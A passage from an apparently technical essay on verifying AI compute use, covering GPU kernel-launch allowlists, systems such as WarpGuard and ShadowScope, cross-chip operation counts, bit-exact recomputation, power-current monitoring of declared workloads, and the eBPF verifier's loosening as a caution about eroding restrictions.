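If the host copies in an input and then tries to launch layer 2, the device rejects the launch because "Input ready" permits only layer 1. The operator can't feed its own numbers into layer 2 or read what layer 1 produced, so it can no longer use a single neuron as a logic gate, which was possible when each layer had its own approval. The operator can still chain complete runs through the host.

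Real models have dozens of layers, which makes the table longer but not more complicated. Text generation adds loops, because each new word goes back through all the layers. Companies that serve models also vary how many requests they process together from moment to moment, and each batch size needs its own entries in the table.

The monitor also has to detect every step, including the launches inside a CUDA graph. A checkpoint between the host and the accelerator doesn't detect those launches. An authority would have to ban conditional nodes, approve a complete graph as a single step, or put the monitor inside the chip.

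### Declaring launches in advance or logging them

An automaton covers every job the authority permits, while a declared compute graph describes one job in detail. The device can check a static declaration in full before the job starts and then compare each launch with it. A dynamic declaration grows as the job runs, and the device checks it at intervals.

Mixture-of-experts models choose their sub-networks as they run, so static declarations don't fit them unless the developer fixes the graph. One way to fix it is to run every sub-network on every word and discard most of the results, but if the model uses 8 of its 256 sub-networks per word, this takes 32 times as much work. Reserving a fixed number of places for words in each sub-network takes less work, though some places stay empty while popular sub-networks have too few.

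Dynamic declarations avoid this problem because the device logs the route each word took, but the log can become very large. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip runs about 10 kernels per second and that each takes about 1 kilobyte to describe, so each chip adds about 10 kilobytes per second. For 100,000 chips working on one job, the log grows by 1 gigabyte per second, or about 86 terabytes per day. For a million chips, it grows by 10 gigabytes per second, which they say is faster than a solid-state drive can write.

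No single device could keep the whole graph, so Petrie and Aarne expect the devices to analyse it together, perhaps each time the developer saves a copy of the weights. Each chip's share is under a gigabyte per day, which is easy to store.

The figure of 10 kernels per second may be far too low for some programs. In one benchmark of scientific software, a program launched 7,901 kernels in 0.56 seconds on a small Nvidia chip, or about 14,000 per second. At 1 kilobyte per launch, 100,000 chips running such a program would produce 1.4 terabytes of records per second. Repetitive programs should compress well, since the device could record a repeat of the same 200 launches in a few bytes. An authority could also cap the launch rate, but this would slow programs made of many tiny launches.

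Petrie and Aarne also warn that badly timed checks could leave gaps, for example if the data in a buffer changes between the check and the launch. Making the chip wait for each check would close such gaps but slow down legitimate work, because developers rely on overlapping launches and copies.

The operator may not want to show its logs to a rival or a regulator. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the device could keep them locked, like an aircraft's flight recorder, until an incident justifies opening them. Regulators could also receive the logs after a delay, once the trade secrets in them have lost their value. Alternatively, a language model could read the logs on the operator's premises and report only whether they comply. Petrie and Aarne recommend dynamic logging with automatic checks as the main target for ambitious research, but say it needs a lot of work before anyone can deploy it.

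### Launch monitoring in WarpGuard

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, built by a team from Nvidia and the University of Oxford, that records launches and ties each one to a rule. It is meant to protect robots and other machines whose safety depends on a GPU. An attacker who gets into a robot's software could replace its obstacle detector with another approved model that rarely reports an obstacle. Both models' kernels have approved hashes, so a hash check alone wouldn't reveal the swap.

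WarpGuard records the paths that the host program and the GPU kernels take through their code and sends the record to a verifier, which compares it with a map of the permitted paths. WarpGuard also records each launch, with a counter, the kernel's hash, the launch dimensions and the call site, which is the place in the host program that issued the launch. A policy lists the kernels and dimensions allowed at each call site. In the robot example, the policy would allow only the obstacle detector at the call site for obstacle detection.

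The host program map and the call-site policies together work like a large automaton over launches. But WarpGuard only reports violations, so another system has to stop the machine.

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, made for robots. They ran it at two levels of detail, recording either every basic block (a stretch of code without branches) or only the start of each function in a GPU kernel.

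| Test programs | Slowdown, every block | Slowdown, functions only |
|---|---|---|
| SPECaccel scientific benchmarks, average | 39.3 times | 26.7 times |
| SPECaccel scientific benchmarks, range | 2.4 to 128 times | 1.2 to 113 times |
| Eight image-processing networks, range | 15.5 to 120 times | 1.9 to 6.9 times |

Most of the slowdown comes from the tools that insert recording code into the programs, not from the recording itself. For the program with 7,901 launches, which normally takes 0.56 seconds, preparing the kernels alone took 63.7 seconds.

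A kernel allowlist needs only the launch records, not the path taken inside each kernel, because reviewers have already studied the code. Recording only launches should add much less overhead than also recording those paths. Lindenmeier and colleagues didn't measure this overhead separately, but Picker's argument checks take under 5 microseconds per launch, which suggests it is low.

WarpGuard has larger gaps as a model for governance. It trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and Nvidia's runtime software, all of which the operator controls. The prototype prints the launch records for a person to compare with the policies. Lindenmeier and colleagues argue that it would detect a substituted kernel, but they didn't test this. It can't handle kernels that a framework such as PyTorch compiles while the program runs. The launch records also leave out the kernel's arguments, so they don't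 show which buffers a launch read and wrote.

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a related system that runs partly inside the chip, divides a GPU program into segments, usually one per kernel, and compares each segment's instruction counts and memory use with a recording of a trusted run. The proposed hardware version slows programs by 4.6% on average. ShadowScope assumes an honest owner, because the program itself marks where each segment starts and ends, and the attacker is an outsider sharing the GPU.

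### A fixed order can still run any program

Even a perfect monitor of launch order wouldn't stop an interpreter. The table-driven Turing machine issues the same six launches in the same order at every step, so a rule enforcing exactly that order would permit every program. Rules about launch order work only when combined with rules about data.

The device could label each buffer with the origin of its contents, such as an approved file, the host or an earlier launch. A launch's output would inherit the labels of all its inputs. The authority could then require the table of rules to come from an approved file, so the operator could no longer supply its own.

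But these labels spread quickly. In a language model, every activation depends on the user's prompt, so all activations after the first layer carry the "host" label. A rule that kept everything with this label out of the first matrix of a multiplication would exclude the operator's own weights, but it would also block attention, which multiplies activations by activations. Schneider's result predicts this kind of stricter-than-necessary policy. The authority would need a more specific rule, such as "in launch 17, the first matrix is the output of launch 15".

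If the rules are that specific for every launch, the operator controls only the model's input. The remaining risk is that an approved model is an interpreter, because its input can then be a program. The device can't detect this from the order of launches or the origin of data, so reviewers have to rule it out before they approve the model.

### Counting operations across chips

A monitor on one chip can't tell whether its neighbours are working on the same model, so Petrie and Aarne propose that a record of past operations should travel with the data. Each chip's interlock keeps a log of the operations that could have influenced the data on the chip, with a separate count for every chip that contributed. It works like this:

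1. The device restarts the chip to clear its memory, and the interlock gives itself a new random identifier with a count of zero.
2. As the chip works, the interlock increases its own count.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its complete log.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new identifiers to its own log. If an identifier is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

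Suppose chips A, B and C work on one job. The numbers are tiny to keep the example readable:

| Event | A's log | B's log | C's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | empty | empty |
| A sends data to B, which does 1,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | empty |
| A does 500 more | A: 2,500 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | empty |
| A and B both send data to C | A: 2,500 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 |
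| C does 300 | A: 2,500 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,500, B: 1,000, C: 300 |

C has done only 300 operations, but according to its log, 3,800 could have contributed to its result. The separate counts prevent double counting. If each chip passed on a single total, C would add 3,000 from B and 2,500 from A to its own 300 and get 5,800, which counts A's first 2,000 operations twice.

The log is small enough to send with the data. Each chip needs a 16-byte identifier and a 12-byte count, so the log for a million chips takes about 30 megabytes, while chips typically exchange gigabytes. The log would add proportionally more overhead to small messages, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that some devices could summarise the counts of whole groups. Switches that sum data in transit would need their own interlocks.

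The count is an upper limit because it includes everything that could have influenced the data, whether or not it did. A cap on the count is therefore a safety property that a device can enforce, but honest users may reach the cap too. At peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. If they all serve a chatbot and exchange data freely, their logs would pass a cap of that size within two days without any training. A company could avoid this by dividing its chips into separate groups, since a group of 64 would take about five years to reach the cap.

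An operator could also try to bring earlier results back in as if they were new data, which would reset the count. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose having an auditor inspect outside data and approve its hash, or having the device require that the data existed long before it enters the chip. With a cap of 10^26 operations and a three-month wait, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs and, by their estimate, at least 30 months. Chatbots need their users' prompts immediately, so the device would let in small amounts of unexplained data and keep a running total. Developers who save a model and continue training it later can attach a signed copy of the log so the count carries over.

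All this assumes that chips can't exchange data without the interlocks. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the devices encrypt their traffic so that only chips on an approved list can read it. They estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over NVLink would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting its PCIe traffic about 0.5%.

### Checking that the record is true

A log that relies on the operator's declarations is useful only if the authority can check them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor could recompute a random part of each result. When a chip multiplies a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 512 matrix, recomputing one output number takes about 8,000 operations, compared with 17 billion for the whole launch. If the chip did something else entirely, nearly every number would be wrong, and a handful of checks would reveal it. Petrie and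 Aarne would like a guarantee processor that can keep up with one of the 192 multiprocessors on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, about 0.5% of the chip's capacity, but think that less might be enough.

A verifier can also sample complete records later. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this is about 96%. The result doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a larger operator doesn't need more checking.

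Rounding makes the comparison harder. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 gives 16,777,216 if the chip adds from left to right, but 16,777,218 if it adds the two ones first. GPUs add numbers in an order that varies with the hardware and software, so recomputing a result often gives a slightly different one even when nobody has cheated. If the verifier tolerates small differences, the operator may be able to hide something in them.

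Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this variation is predictable. When he ran standard inference software on several Nvidia GPUs under fixed conditions, he got identical results every time, except with kernels in which threads add to a shared number in whatever order they finish. Modern inference software rarely uses such kernels. He then wrote a CPU program that imitates the GPUs' rounding. For an attention block of Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly.

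To make this possible, the operator has to record five things:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights
- how it split the model across chips
- the software versions and any custom kernels
- the number of requests in each batch

The operator only needs to store a hash of the model's last internal values, not the intermediate numbers, because almost any change earlier in the calculation would alter the hash. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each on a model with 100 billion active parameters would keep about three high-end server CPUs busy for a day, not counting a tenfold or greater overhead for imitating the GPU.

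The method covers only inference so far. Training software more often uses the unpredictable kind of addition, although some developers already avoid it. The emulator also does not include mixture-of-experts models, and Cankaya tested only Nvidia hardware.

Recomputation also can't detect work that the operator never recorded. Every record in a log can be correct while the chip spends a tenth of its time on something the log leaves out. Unreported requests in a batch can change the rounding of the reported ones, which would reveal the unreported requests, but Cankaya found that this effect disappears when the model reads texts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

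A verifier can look for unrecorded work by measuring the chip from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor around a power cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference, training and other work. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted activities (idling, reading prompts and generating text). The monitor divides the signal into five-second windows and flags any that look unlike the permitted work. It raises an alarm when it flags three out of five consecutive windows.

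The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Earlier studies, which Kimpson summarises, trained classifiers on examples and reached 97 to 98% accuracy in recognising training, but some disguises that weren't among the examples lowered it considerably. Kimpson's approach needs no such examples, because it only checks whether the chip is doing what the operator declared.

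The method depends on the reference recordings. If they leave out a permitted activity, the monitor raises constant alarms, which alert the verifier to the problem. If the operator trains during the recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training, and the verifier would get no warning. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly test the monitor with work it should flag.

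His evidence comes from a single GPU running a model with 168 million parameters, and the disguises didn't adapt to the detector. The test day contained less than half an hour of text generation, so the false-alarm rate during inference could be as high as six per hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 alarms per hour across 100,000 chips. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be an innocent software change.

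This check is useful for an allowlist because it doesn't depend on the host or on which kernels the operator uses. Training composed from inference kernels should still look different from inference, although Kimpson didn't test that. The check works only if the operator has to declare its workloads, because if it may run the approved kernels in any order, no workload counts as undeclared.

### How restrictions erode

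Rules this strict would affect many honest users, who would ask for exceptions. Something similar has already happened in Linux with eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the core of the operating system. (This core is also called the kernel, but it is unrelated to GPU kernels.) Linux loads an eBPF program only if a component called the verifier can prove that the program is safe, including that it will finish.

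The verifier used to limit every program to 4,096 instructions. In March 2019, Starovoitov (2019) submitted a change that lifted this limit for programs loaded by administrators and instead made the verifier stop after examining a million instructions. Starovoitov wrote in the accompanying note that users had in effect already found ways around the old limit. One technique is the tail call, in which one program hands over to another. Linux allowed up to 32 of these in a row, so users could chain programs that the verifier had approved individually into a sequence of more than 130,000 instructions.

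The same happened with loops. In April 2019, the developers wrote in a documentation update, *bpf*, that it was "not clear yet" whether they could support loops safely. Linux 5.3 introduced loops with a fixed maximum number of passes, according to *Did you know?* (2023), a blog post on the size limit. The verifier still works through these loops one pass at a time, so nested loops can reach the million-instruction limit. In *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, Zingerman (2026) presented work on letting the verifier accept ordinary loops without checking each pass, because the current workarounds force programmers to rewrite their code.

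Linux developers also added helper functions that eBPF programs can call. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that some of them let programs bypass the verifier's safety guarantees and do things it would otherwise forbid.

Most of these changes didn't undermine the verifier's purpose, which is to keep programs from crashing or hijacking the system. A long program that provably finishes is no more dangerous than a short one. An allowlist meant to prevent training has less room for concessions because it limits the computation itself. Requests for a kernel that sets conditions, a new matrix shape or an exemption for small adapters might each be reasonable, but granting any of them would expand what the operator can build.

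Linux still applies the old limit of 4,096 instructions to users without special privileges, whom it trusts least. Operators under an allowlist are in a similar position, which might help an authority refuse requests to loosen its restrictions. But they may be large companies or governments, whose requests are harder to refuse than an ordinary Linux user's.
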